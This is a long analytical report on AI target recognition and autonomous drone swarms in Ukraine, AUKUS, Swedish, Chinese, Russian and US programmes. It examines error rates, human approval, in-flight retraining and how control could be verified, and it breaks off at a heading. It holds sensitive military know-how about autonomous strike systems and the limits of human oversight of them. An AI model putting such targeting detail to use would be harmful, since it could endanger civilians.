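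The ministry's figure for recognition covers only equipment. Denys Shmyhal said in 2025 that automatic detection identified 70 per cent of individual pieces of Russian equipment, according to UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network*. The detection didn't yet work at night. Andreasen applies the same percentage to equipment *visible* in the video, which would exclude a well-hidden gun.

Readers also cannot tell from Shmyhal's 70 per cent figure how many of the alerts are wrong. In the farmland search, software with that detection rate would find 14 of the 20 guns. If it wrongly marked 1 per cent of everything else, it would add about 100 false alarms, and 12 per cent of its marks would be right. If it wrongly marked only 0.1 per cent, it would add about ten false alarms, and 58 per cent of its marks would be right. An officer would have to treat the two lists very differently.

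The ministry counts hits, but a hit on a misidentified object can look like any other. Kupriienko says that Swarmer's tests aim to reduce the error rate and trace the cause of every error, but doesn't give the rate. Even a rough error rate from the front would be more useful than another laboratory score, and Ukraine may be better placed than any other country to measure one. Delta already holds the pictures, the labels, the names of the people who entered them and the reports on what happened. A team with no stake in the results could draw a few thousand entries at random, including some that officers rejected, and check them against later evidence.

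### Combat video and points for hits

Ukraine trains its recognition models on millions of hours of drone video from the war. This should help with the weaknesses found in laboratory tests, because the footage contains real camouflage, smoke and bad weather. Kupriienko complained on the podcast that computer vision had learned from "cats from the internet" and that nothing worked on the battlefield. CSIS describes small models that run on cheap chips in the drone and can be retrained quickly when conditions change.

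The ministry restricts access to the videos, but companies can train their models on selected material in a protected environment. Frag Out! Magazine reports that they do so without direct access to the data. The United Kingdom and Ukraine signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 that will open the Avengers database for training AI, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

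Someone has to label combat video, and a label taken from the original mission repeats whatever the crew believed at the time. If a crew mistook a farm vehicle for a military truck and destroyed it, the clip could enter the collection as an example of a military truck, and a model trained on it would be more likely to repeat the mistake. Drones also film where people send them, so the collection probably holds many trenches and armoured vehicles and fewer ordinary farmyards. A model trained on video from the front in Donetsk may therefore do badly where civilians still live. The data can still be useful, but a buyer should ask who checked the labels and how many pictures contain no target.

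The same records determine which units get rewards. Under a programme called Army of Drones.Bonus, or ePoints, units earn points for strikes that Delta has confirmed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says this helps it assess units and reward the most effective. Reconnaissance crews can also earn points for targets reported more than 20 kilometres beyond the front line, with extra points if somebody then hits the target, according to the ministry's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*.

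The scheme makes sense because an army with too few drones should send them to crews that use them well. Requiring confirmation also discourages false claims of success and leaves evidence that an investigator could examine later. But the published rules reward finding and hitting targets, and don't mention points for a crew that looks again and reports that a suspected howitzer is a grain auger. The extra points give a reconnaissance crew an interest in the attack going ahead. Even a small incentive may sway an honest reviewer who is tired and looking at an ambiguous picture. The ministry could reduce this incentive by deducting points for mistaken identifications and awarding some for well-founded rejections, if it audited both.

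### Who approves, and the case for necessity

Ukrainian officials say AI helps commanders but leaves the decisions to them. The ministry describes tools in Delta that detect, recognise and analyse objects, and officials told Méheut and Konovalova that they want AI throughout the system so that commanders can decide faster. Swarmer says a human makes the final decision to strike. According to The Kyiv Independent, people using the software only select targets and authorise strikes.

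These statements promise a human decision but don't specify how long a person must look, what evidence that person must see, or whether the operator who finds a target may also approve it. Swarmer is also describing its own product. Andreasen's account of people reviewing each alert is more independent, though Andreasen admires Delta and wants the US Army to license it. CSIS authors expect this kind of coordination software to make such decisions without an operator soon, and they propose treating the software itself as a weapon.

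Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned the United Nations that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as next year, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian companies that make AI-guided drones, told NPR that the technology gives the weaker side an asymmetric advantage and "can make you 10,000 times more effective". That number is a sales claim, but his argument is serious. Russia has more soldiers and artillery, and it is also fielding highly autonomous drones such as the V2U. If Ukraine refuses to automate, more of its soldiers may die doing work that a machine could do, and it may lose territory, leaving the citizens there under occupation.

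UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the issue as a balance between survival, autonomy and ethics. Self-defence is a good reason for Ukraine to fight with every tool it can build, but it doesn't help an officer determine whether the figure by the tree line is a soldier. A false alarm wastes a scarce drone even when it harms nobody. Most of the fighting is on Ukrainian land, so the civilians a mistaken strike would kill there are mostly Ukrainians, and the blue frames on the screen mark Ukrainian soldiers.

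Some of this automation is therefore much easier to justify by necessity than the rest. By the officer's figures, Swarmer's software frees six of the nine people a three-drone mission would otherwise need. If the army assigned one of those six to check targets before the bombers act, it would keep most of the saving in manpower. The check might add about 20 seconds to an attack on a trench, which would matter little because a trench can't move. The same delay might let a truck escape under trees, and a commander under attack would find it much harder to accept.

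## British, AUKUS and Swedish trials of shared drones and recognition models

In April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States sent a mixed group of drones over Upavon airfield in southern England to find and follow military vehicles. The three countries develop defence technology together under the AUKUS partnership. During the trial they exchanged recognition models (the trained part of target recognition software) and retrained models while the drones were flying. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) lists both as world firsts.

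Developers retrain a model by showing it newly labelled pictures of things it used to miss or confuse. Doing this near the front makes sense because models in laboratory tests lost much of their accuracy in unfamiliar surroundings. In Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025), Hellander of Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes software for retraining models in the field, warns that systems without updates may lose their relevance when people need them most. Scaleout has a commercial interest in this warning, but the laboratory results support it.

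### What the AUKUS governments reported

The vehicles on the ground at Upavon included a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, a self-propelled gun and an Eastern Bloc troop carrier, according to Janes. Forces News reports that the retraining was meant to improve the models' performance against known targets and to add targets that appeared during the trial. More than 70 military staff, civilian staff and contractors attended, according to Defence Connect's *UK hosts first AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*.

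The Australian release calls the trial a reconnaissance mission. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* describes a swarm that detected and tracked military targets. The War Zone's headline, *Drone swarms got targeting system updates in flight in recent AUKUS demo*, goes further by referring to a targeting system. All three descriptions are defensible, since reconnaissance can lead to target nomination.

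The Australian release has no figures for vehicles found, vehicles missed or false alarms before or after the retraining. The trial is therefore good evidence that allies can pass models between their drones, but weak evidence that the models improved. A model that learned in flight to recognise the troop carrier could have become worse at telling a tank from a tractor, and detecting this would require testing it on the same pictures before and after retraining.

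*Dstl AI success with AUKUS* (2023) reports that by December 2023, American maritime patrol aircraft had used British algorithms to process data for the first time. In February and March 2024, Australian, British and American drones flew in the same airspace during a US Army exercise, while a joint team retrained their models. Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials* gives the purpose as faster "identification and disabling of ground targets", so within a year the stated aim had moved from tracking vehicles to helping attack them. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, called the trial the first use of such systems "in a real-time military environment". That can only be true of AUKUS, because Israel had already used such systems over Gaza in 2021. According to Janes, the partners plan to put the technology on their national platforms once it is proven.

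In *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* (2024), the British government commits the partners to following international law and using AI safely and responsibly in this work. Such a commitment is much easier to assess if it comes with a test that a model can fail.

### AWE26 and the rules for a shared swarm

The British Army's annual warfighting experiment addressed rules in 2026. Australian, British and American troops spent three weeks near Copehill Down, a mock village on Salisbury Plain. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), they spent the first two weeks planning and preparing, and in the third the countries took turns flying missions to see how well their systems shared data. Because they took turns, the experiment probably tested whether one country's findings reached the others, not whether three swarms could search the same ground together.

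A British swarm sent the information it collected to a British server, which passed it "straight away" to an American and an Australian server. This arrangement is useful for oversight because each country has a point where it can record or withhold what it sends. But if the servers forward everything immediately, no person checks the information at that point.

The team compared a swarm's rules to the orders a soldier receives. A swarm needs clear limits on what it may do before it acts, and the British Army describes getting three countries to agree on them as a key part of the experiment. It has not published the rules or explained where the countries disagreed. The comparison with a soldier is only partly apt, because a soldier ordered to report howitzers can see children climbing on one and realise that the report should mention them, while software reports the children only if somebody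 anticipated that case.

Soldiers also supplied images to train the AI, a job they are well placed to do because they know the equipment. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards reported adding "a significant number of images of battlefield items" and called the work "a mammoth task". The British Army's account says that the AI must learn to tell friendly forces from enemy ones, but it doesn't mention civilians, and a system with only those two categories could not classify a farmer correctly. The Army also expects accuracy to rise with the amount of data, but more pictures of tanks would do little to reduce false alarms from grain augers.

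The main published result is that the three systems could exchange information quickly. The British Army gives no figures for delay, recognition accuracy or rejected reports. It plans a larger experiment next year that mixes real and virtual drones to reach the size of a combat swarm. That would be a good time to publish how many false alarms the three countries passed to one another.

### Sweden's reconnaissance swarm

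Sweden presented its own drone swarm in January 2025. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters take off over snowy forest and send pictures to operators on the ground. The arms company Saab designed the control software with Swedish defence agencies but did not supply the drones. One operator can assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone. The drones in a swarm can carry different sensors, which makes a second look from another drone more useful.

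Jennings's *Sweden to field fast-tracked 'swarming drone' capability, says defence minister* reports that the minister, Pål Jonson, said a single soldier would control up to 100 drones, more than the number given in the video. The army planned to test the system that March, and its possible tasks included identifying targets, according to SOFX's *Sweden to Test Advanced Drone Swarm Technology in March* (2025).

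Small drones like these can fly for only around 30 minutes, according to Gosselin-Malo. If each of the 100 drones marked one object per flight and the soldier spent 20 seconds checking each mark, the checks would take 33 minutes, leaving the soldier no time to direct the swarm.

### A strike inside a human-drawn map

In January 2026, a Swedish test removed the human check on individual targets. A single small drone flew over a snowy test range at Karlskoga, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), which retells a TechRadar article, reports that people defined and started the mission and that a standby pilot never intervened. The original article, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*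 (2026), adds in its headline that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

The weapon was ALMA, a concept from the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, and the recognition software came from Scaleout. Only one drone flew, so this wasn't a swarm. Scaleout says the logical next step is for drones to divide an area and hand targets to each other.

The accounts conflict on the drone's connection and the test's location. InternetUA reports a continuous radio connection throughout the test, while Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) opens with a drone that has no network connection. Both may be right, since the drone apparently did all its computing on board, and the testers kept a link so that the pilot could step in. If so, the test doesn't show how the system behaves when nobody can call it off. Scaleout's article also needs some care as a source, because it sets the scene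 "deep in the Swedish arctic", although Karlskoga is hundreds of kilometres south of the Arctic Circle.

The sources also conflict on the target. Scaleout says the drone was to recognise a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, but doesn't list an armoured engineering vehicle. The engineering vehicle may have stood in for one of the three, which would be normal in a test, or someone may have described the target loosely. The difference matters because the claim that the drone chose well depends on which target was correct. According to InternetUA, BAE Systems Bofors didn't mention the strike in its own press release on the event.

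Autonomous weapon systems are usually defined by what happens after activation, and according to these accounts, the drone meets that definition. People decided where it would fly and which kinds of target to prioritize, and software decided which vehicle to hit. This isn't entirely new. InternetUA points out that the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions nobody knew at launch. But the Harpy responds to radar signals, and few civilian objects emit similar ones, whereas a drone that relies on a camera has to distinguish military vehicles from all others.

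The standby pilot is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Scaleout says the system can react without an operator if a higher-priority target comes into view during the mission. A pilot who was content to let the drone approach a legitimate target may then have only seconds to judge a different one. The British MP Obese-Jecty warned about much the same ability, which Scaleout presents as a feature.

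### What a boundary controls

A boundary on a map controls a drone in the same way as the "box" that planners learned to give the Perdix drones, but it has to restrict much more when the drone can attack. It usually comes with a time limit and a list of permitted targets.

| Limit | What a person decides before launch | What can still go wrong inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Where the drone may search or attack | Civilians or friendly troops enter, or the drone misjudges its own position or the target's |
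| Time | When the permission starts and ends | The area changes before the permission runs out |
| Class of object | Which types the drone may attack | The software gives a harmless object a permitted label, or the label is right but the vehicle is friendly or its crew is surrendering |

Limiting the search to a small area limits the harm a bad model can do. Suppose the commander in the farmland search draws a line around a wood that holds 200 of the district's 10,000 objects. The same software, which wrongly marks 1 per cent of harmless objects, would wrongly mark about two in the wood, compared with 100 in the whole district. A larger share of its marks would be correct only if the commander chose the wood because of what was already known about it. If earlier reconnaissance had placed five guns there, the software would find four or five of them, and about 70 per cent of its marks would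 be correct. If the commander had picked the wood at random, it would contain 0.4 guns on average, and only 15 per cent of the marks would be correct, the same as for the whole district.

That knowledge goes out of date. Suppose someone confirms that there are no civilians in the wood, and that civilian cars drive in at random times, one every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one has entered after *t* minutes is

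1 − e^(−*t*/10)

or about 18 per cent after two minutes, 63 per cent after ten and 95 per cent after 30. A car that drives in won't necessarily come to harm, since the software must also mistake it for a target or the car must be close to a real one when the drone strikes. But the line on the map gives no protection against either. A shorter time limit does, and so does a fresh look just before the attack.

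The recognition software enforces the class limit, so the limit fails whenever the software is wrong. If the software has labelled the auger "howitzer", a rule that allows attacks only on howitzers will let the attack proceed. Place and time limits are more reliable when a model is poor because they don't depend on recognition. They do depend on the drone's estimate of its position, which jamming of satellite navigation can make uncertain. A drone inside the line can also detect vehicles outside it, so the place limit has to apply to the target's position as well as the aircraft's. Scaleout's article doesn't mention the map or explain what the drone would have done at its edge.

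Boundaries work best where very little can enter, such as a stretch of open sea or a closed test range. The organisers at Karlskoga could control who was on the ground, but an army fighting near a village usually can't. Without a check on each target, that army may not know who or what is inside the boundary.

### Who tests a retrained model

A person who sets these limits relies on a particular version of the software, and retraining can replace that version afterwards. The new model may recognise a new type of launcher but also wrongly mark more farm machinery. If armies can retrain a model in flight, they need to decide which tests it must pass before a drone uses it, and who must run them.

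A unit can be reasonably sure that a new model wrongly marks fewer than 1 per cent of harmless objects if the model makes no mistakes on 300 pictures of them. A model with a true error rate of 1 per cent would pass that test only about 5 per cent of the time. If a person needs 20 seconds to label each picture, preparing the test takes an hour and 40 minutes. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 pictures and nearly 17 hours. The test pictures must be different from those used in retraining, or the model may pass only because it was trained on them.

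A unit could automatically test every new model on a stored set of labelled pictures, which would be fast enough for a model retrained in flight. But those pictures come from places the army already knows, and the model was retrained because the new place looked different. A sensible compromise would be to use the new model immediately for reconnaissance, where a false alarm usually requires only a second look, but keep it off armed drones until someone has tested it on local pictures. Governments that review new weapons for legality would also have to decide how much retraining makes a weapon new.

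Scaleout's products make it possible to skip this step. According to Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026), the products can send updated models to whole swarms "without manual intervention", and a single station in the field can select pictures, label them, train the model and deploy it. This is convenient for a unit with a poor connection, but the people who labelled the pictures may then be the only ones who judge the result. If they mistook an auger for a gun when labelling, they would probably repeat the mistake when testing the model.

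Scaleout also offers *federated learning*, in which each battalion trains on its own pictures and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Software combines the changes and sends the improved model to everyone. A battalion that meets a new kind of camouflage can help the others without sharing its footage, which matters a great deal to allies who don't share everything. However, the others can't inspect the labels behind the change. Summaries in Scaleout's *Research & Insights* suggest that combining many contributions dilutes wrong labels from a few participants, but that deliberate tampering by a minority can be hard to detect.

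Sharing a model also weakens a check that allies would otherwise provide, because drones with the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If a British drone and an American one both report a "howitzer", the officer may treat the American report as confirmation by an ally when it adds little evidence. The partners could keep most of the benefit by sharing pictures and test results while one of them maintains a separately trained model to recheck identifications.

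### When one country's drone guides another's weapon

Suppose a British drone marks a howitzer, the servers pass the report on, and only an American battery is in range. The American officer who orders the attack must verify the target using British evidence. The British staff who sent it may know that the recognition model does badly in fog but be unable to warn the battery in time.

The project lead at AWE26 said that machines from different countries need "common languages". Choosing the language is partly a decision about oversight, because if the agreed message format has no field for the picture, the time of the sighting or the model version, all three countries lose that information whenever they rely on each other's reports.

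The three countries' rules may differ too. Britain and Australia have ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out the duty to verify targets. The United States has not, though all three accept that they may attack only military targets. One country might require a person to look at live video before an attack, while another accepts a recent photograph. The partners could apply the strictest rule to any attack that uses shared information, which is simple but lets the most cautious country block the others' attacks. They could let the country that fires apply its own rules, but Britain might then supply information for an attack that its own officers would have refused. Or each country could attach conditions to its reports, such as requiring a second look before any attack. This is the most flexible option, but it works only if the receiving software displays the conditions and someone has time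 to meet them. The British Army hasn't said which of these, if any, the three countries chose.

*Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) describes a vision, seen at a NATO event in Latvia in November 2026, of radically expanded networked targeting across the alliance. Norway and Sweden have tested ground robots together with drones, according to hartpunkt's *Drohnenkriegsführung* (2026). Sweden has also bought a Danish reconnaissance drone whose software links it to an attack drone, as Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true* reports. The attraction, according to Army Technology, is that the paired drones close the gap between finding a target and striking it, during which armies have traditionally passed target data to commanders and then requested artillery or air support. Commanders have also had the chance to refuse a strike during that gap.

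### Tracing an error

Suppose the American battery destroys the auger and kills the farmer. The British drone used a model that an Australian team had retrained that morning, partly on American pictures. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need the drone's picture, the label and its confidence score, the exact version of the model, the pictures and labels used to train it, and any test results. They would also need the limits in force at the time and a record of who approved the attack and what that person saw. If any one country withholds its share of this evidence, the others may be unable to tell a labelling mistake from a bad model or a careless approval.

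Some of this is technically easy. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says the system records every version of a model and the training session that produced it, which the company calls a complete audit trail. The drones also store what they detected, when, and with what confidence. These records could show that the false label first appeared after the morning's retraining. They wouldn't necessarily show why, because in federated learning the pictures stay with the unit that took them. That unit would have to keep the pictures and agree to hand them over.

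The record of an attack is most likely to be missing when there is no radio link, which is the situation these weapons are meant for. Scaleout's drones store their findings during a loss of contact and send them once it returns. A drone that is also the munition may destroy itself first, along with the image that led to the attack. Unless a second drone films the strike or the weapon carries a recorder built to survive it, investigators would know which model the army had loaded and what area a person had drawn, but not what image the software used to select the target.

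## Chinese and Russian swarm systems and how much can be verified

Foreign analysts know about Chinese and Russian drone swarms mainly from state television, company statements and drones that fell in Ukraine. This evidence is fairly good for identifying the equipment the drones carry, but poor for determining which decisions people make.

### Ninety-six drones and one operator

On 25 March 2026, Chinese state television showed what it called the first full demonstration of Atlas, a swarm system bearing the logo of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) describes a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The launcher carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, so emptying it takes about two minutes and 20 seconds. One operator can control up to 96 drones,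 or two full launchers. Some drones carry cameras, and others carry munitions or electronic warfare equipment. The crew can change the mix and the launch order, for example to send reconnaissance drones first. CCTV doesn't give the mix used in the demonstration.

Staff had set up three similar-looking targets on a test range, and the system reportedly picked out the command vehicle and hit it. An engineer, Zhang Wei, announced on camera that the swarm had "autonomously identified the command vehicle" and that "we will carry out an autonomous strike". He therefore had time to speak between the identification and the strike, but it is unclear whether anyone had to approve the strike.

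CCTV published a list of the shots next to its narration, which makes it easier to separate the two. The 79-second clip shows a vehicle launching drones, an operator at work, several screens, a drone hitting a target and, at the end, an animation. The list doesn't mention 96 drones in the air. That figure comes from the narration, as do the claims that the drones share information and adjust to gusts. One shot shows a "designated target" on a screen, but the list doesn't specify whether a person or the software designated it.

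Even the order of events is uncertain. CCTV's narration puts the identification of the vehicle before the attacking swarm launched, while EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026), which relies on the Chinese newspaper Global Times, puts it afterwards. If CCTV is right, something other than the attacking swarm found the vehicle, perhaps drones launched earlier, and a person could have approved the target before the swarm took off.

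One correct choice among three objects is also weak evidence of good recognition, because a guess would succeed a third of the time. Three correct choices in a row would be much better, since luck would produce them less than 4 per cent of the time. The test was also far easier than a real search. With one target among three objects, the software from the farmland search would be right in about 98 per cent of its marks, compared with 15 per cent in the district. (Decoys that closely resemble the target would lower the 98 per cent.)

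In September, CETC's own research institute warned that the spectacle of hundreds of drones flying together is not the same as combat effectiveness, according to Liang (2026) in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*.

The engineers' most important claim for oversight is that with "zero signal" the drones "still know how to complete the mission together", as quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). In January, Chinese researchers made a milder claim about a 200-drone swarm, which they said could plan its own paths and keep searching under interference (DroneXL, 2026). The engineers' claim is more worrying if the drones are armed, because without a signal the one operator who can otherwise direct 96 drones could not direct them, and nobody could approve or stop an attack.

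### Rostec's ten munitions

Rostec, Russia's state-owned arms group, announced a smaller system of loitering munitions based on the Supercam reconnaissance drone on 14 April 2026. Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area before diving into a target. Rostec (2026) describes a test in which the drones searched a proving ground and the first to detect a target sent the data to the others. After a human operator confirmed the target, all the drones attacked it. Software identified the target, set the order of attack and assigned one drone to record data. One operator can control ten munitions.

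Rostec's statement is clearer about the human role than CCTV's narration because it places an operator's confirmation between detection and attack. But one confirmation committed the whole group, so one mistaken identification would have sent every drone in it against the wrong target. Rostec doesn't say what the operator saw, how long the operator looked or whether the operator could call the drones back. The recording drone's footage could be useful evidence if the drone films the target before the first strike and Rostec's customers keep the recording.

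UNITED24 Media notes that nobody has independently verified the system. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, was promoting swarms from 2021, including a large drone that would manage up to ten small ones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* found no public evidence that anyone had fielded them, and Ukrainian soldiers its researchers asked couldn't confirm any use. Rostec's test may well have happened as described, but a Russian announcement of a swarm is weak evidence that soldiers will get one.

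### The V2U and its missing modem

Ukraine has taken apart many of Russia's V2U small attack drones, so the evidence that they exist does not depend on company statements. Russia first used the V2U in combat in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Ukrainian military intelligence found a camera, a computer module made by the American company Nvidia, and storage for pictures of the terrain, which the drone can probably compare with the ground below to navigate. Ukrainian intelligence concluded that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself.

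The same drones also had a mobile internet connection with a Ukrainian SIM card that a pilot could use to fly them by hand, so these early wrecks are consistent with either a piloted or an autonomous attack. CSIS reports that drones recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, while those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. If the examiners are right, nobody could have approved a target that a later drone found after launch.

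The best-known V2U attack came before this change. In May 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected V2U wrecks, reported that seven V2Us had attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk. He said the drones apparently noticed vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. CSIS treats the incident as evidence of autonomous target selection and group decisions. But by CSIS's own dates, V2Us still had modems a month later, so a pilot could have spotted the vehicles. Long War Journal is more careful and offers two explanations if the drones did choose civilian targets themselves. The software may have failed to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to attack both, since soldiers on each side use civilian cars.

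It is also uncertain whether V2Us form a true swarm. They have flown in groups of up to six or seven, with different colours painted on their wings. CSIS suggests that each drone recognises its neighbours by these colours and adjusts its course to theirs, but says this is an inference. Russian engineers have also built a reconnaissance version, with a parachute for landing and extra batteries in place of the warhead.

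### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that software would then have chosen the exact target, most likely propane tanks (reprinted in the San Juan Daily Star). Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

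That description is only partly right. A person chose to send an explosive drone to a petrol station, and the drone apparently hit the wall before reaching the station. The three people died because the drone crashed, and there is no sign that its software selected them. The case is better evidence of how Russia designs such drones than of a machine deciding to kill particular people.

The evidence about the design is fairly strong. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that investigators read unencrypted pictures and code from drones that had failed to explode, and that the code showed which objects the software had learned to attack. Reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two such wrecks, according to Meduza (2026). The code is stronger evidence than the modules because, as Nvidia points out, its chips have many uses. The same chip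 could help a drone follow a target that a pilot had picked.

Both sides now say that Russia has autonomous drones, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ukraine has reason to alarm its allies and Russia has reason to boast. In September, RT's *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026) reported that Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, had named the V2U and a new version of the Molniya drone as autonomous. Russian experts told RT, a state outlet, that Russia had used such technology for a long time. Beskrestnov also said that Russian software can recognise a soldier by his weapon, which would endanger an armed civilian or a farmer whose spade it mistook for a weapon.

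### Two statements in one paper

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* seems to contradict itself. It says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where the "edge" is the drone itself, but also that "Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". It calls the V2U "fully autonomous" immediately after the first statement.

The sentences can both be true if they are based on different standards of autonomy. The paper describes genuine autonomy as giving a machine a goal and letting it work out the rest, including the route, the target and the method of attack. A V2U without a modem does less than this. People load its maps, train it to recognize certain objects and send it to an area, and it has only one way to attack. But it can still be "fully autonomous" in the narrower sense that nobody intervenes after launch, which is how people usually define an autonomous weapon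 system. The other CSIS paper supports this reading by describing Russia's achievement as "functional independence" rather than comprehensive autonomy.

| Claim about the V2U | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| It can fly and attack without an operator | Late-2025 wrecks with no means of communication | Strong, if the examiners missed nothing |
| Its software can recognise targets | Computer module, recovered software | Fairly strong |
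| It has chosen targets in real attacks | Behaviour seen from outside, plus the missing modems | Moderate for late 2025, weak for Velykyi Burluk |
| It coordinates with other V2Us | Wing colours and observed formations | Weak |
| It can plan a whole mission from a general goal | None published | None |

The stronger sentence appears where the paper urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy at once. A reader who saw only that sentence would think Russia is further ahead than the evidence shows. CSIS's paper on Russia says more cautiously that Russia has "likely" fielded such a system. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes the drones that both sides have deployed as semi-autonomous and considers hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous ones plausible within a few years.

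### What Beijing and Moscow say about human control

China and Russia both endorse human control, but in terms that leave them wide discretion. China's 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it covered, including no human control at any point in the task and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five, one with a stop button falls outside the definition. Atlas, which has an operator at a desk, fits this position easily. An armed swarm that kept operating without any signal would be harder to reconcile with it, unless the drones were built to abandon the attack when the link failed.

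In its papers for the same talks, Russia accepts that human control matters but leaves its form to each state. It also counts limits on targets, time and area as control. Rostec's system, in which an operator confirms a target, would meet almost any version of this standard. The V2U without a modem could meet it too, as long as someone had set its area and list of targets before launch, so the standard doesn't restrict much.

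Russian domestic law is unlikely to add a stricter rule. A draft concept for AI regulation from August 2025 refers to a "human-centered approach" and forbids harm to humans, but the AI bill that Russia released for public discussion in March 2026 exempts defence and security, according to CSIS.

### Why a video or a wreck can't show an approval

If a person approves a target, they usually do so at a ground station, by looking at an image and pressing a button. Footage of the strike would look the same whether the operator had approved that particular vehicle, had approved any vehicle of its type an hour earlier, or had approved nothing. CCTV showed an operator at work, which proves only that an operator was present.

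Experts can sometimes learn more from how a drone flies. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that a human appeared to be steering a Russian Lancet munition in footage of its attack on a sea drone, although reports had suggested that AI guided the final approach. Their assessment covers only the steering in the last seconds, so it doesn't establish whether a person or AI chose the target.

An examiner can sometimes use captured hardware to rule out an approval sent to a drone after launch, but can't use it to confirm one. A drone with no radio can't have received an approval after launch, although a person may have picked a fixed target, such as a building, beforehand. A drone with a working radio could have received an approval, but the radio doesn't show that anyone sent one.

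Published performance figures can also show that an operator would not have time to check each target carefully. If 48 Atlas drones attacked 48 different targets three seconds apart, the interval at which they were launched, an operator approving each target as its drone arrived would have three seconds per target. If they all attacked one vehicle, a single approval could cover them, and the operator might have several minutes to give it. CCTV's figures don't show which kind of attack the system is meant for.

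### Records that could show it

The most direct evidence would be matching logs from the ground station and the drone. The ground station would record the picture the operator saw, when it appeared, who approved the attack and when. The drone would record the order it received and when it began its attack. If the operator approved an attack on a howitzer at 14:02:10 but the drone had begun it at 14:02:05, the approval came too late to matter. If the picture had been on screen for only two seconds before the operator approved the attack, the approval was probably careless.

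A government could forge both logs. Giving each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the previous entry makes later changes easier to detect, but it doesn't help if the log was false from the start. A captured drone would be a better check, because its memory would hold a copy that the government could no longer edit.

Inspectors could test whether the system needs approval to attack. They would put a target in front of it, withhold approval and see whether it attacked, then repeat the test with the radio link cut. The result would apply only to the software they tested, since the approval requirement may be a setting that someone can switch off in a minute. Inspectors would therefore also need to compare that software with the version on drones in the field.

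Neither the logs nor such an inspection would show whether operators catch mistakes. Testers could measure this by hiding 20 harmless objects among the nominations. An operator who catches one false target in five would approve all 20 only about 1 per cent of the time, so one who approved them all would almost certainly be checking very little. The share of nominations operators reject in real operations would also be useful, but only alongside the number they should have rejected.

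Armies have an understandable reason to keep these results secret, because a list of objects that fool the software would help an enemy build decoys. But they could show the results to inspectors without publishing them. Until some government agrees to this, outsiders will depend on wrecked drones for evidence. Much of what they know about the software in Russian drones comes from data that Russia left unencrypted and could easily encrypt in future.

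## The United States swarm programme, from Swarm Forge to a new command

On 8 January 2026, troops at Camp Blanding, a National Guard base in Florida, sent four small drones toward a column of inflatable tanks and destroyed three of the tanks. A defence official called this the first "kinetic drone swarm" on American soil, meaning that the drones attacked simulated targets with live explosives. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), one drone guided the other three, and a single operator commanded the group. The event previewed Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme that tests companies' swarms with soldiers and aims to field the ones that work.

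Auterion (2026), whose software coordinated the drones, reports three strike drones and three targets, so the leader was probably a fourth, unarmed drone. It says the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach. If so, a person selected the targets, and the software contributed mainly to the engagement step of the kill chain.

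Neither account explains how anyone found the targets, what the operator saw and for how long, or whether one authorisation covered all three drones. The organisers presumably knew where the tanks were, and neither account mentions a civilian vehicle or any other object that the operator should have refused to attack. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the swarm had used AI, the official didn't specify. Auterion calls the setting contested and operationally realistic, but its announcement doesn't mention jamming, and inflatable tanks on a test range are easy targets.

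### Five points on a tank
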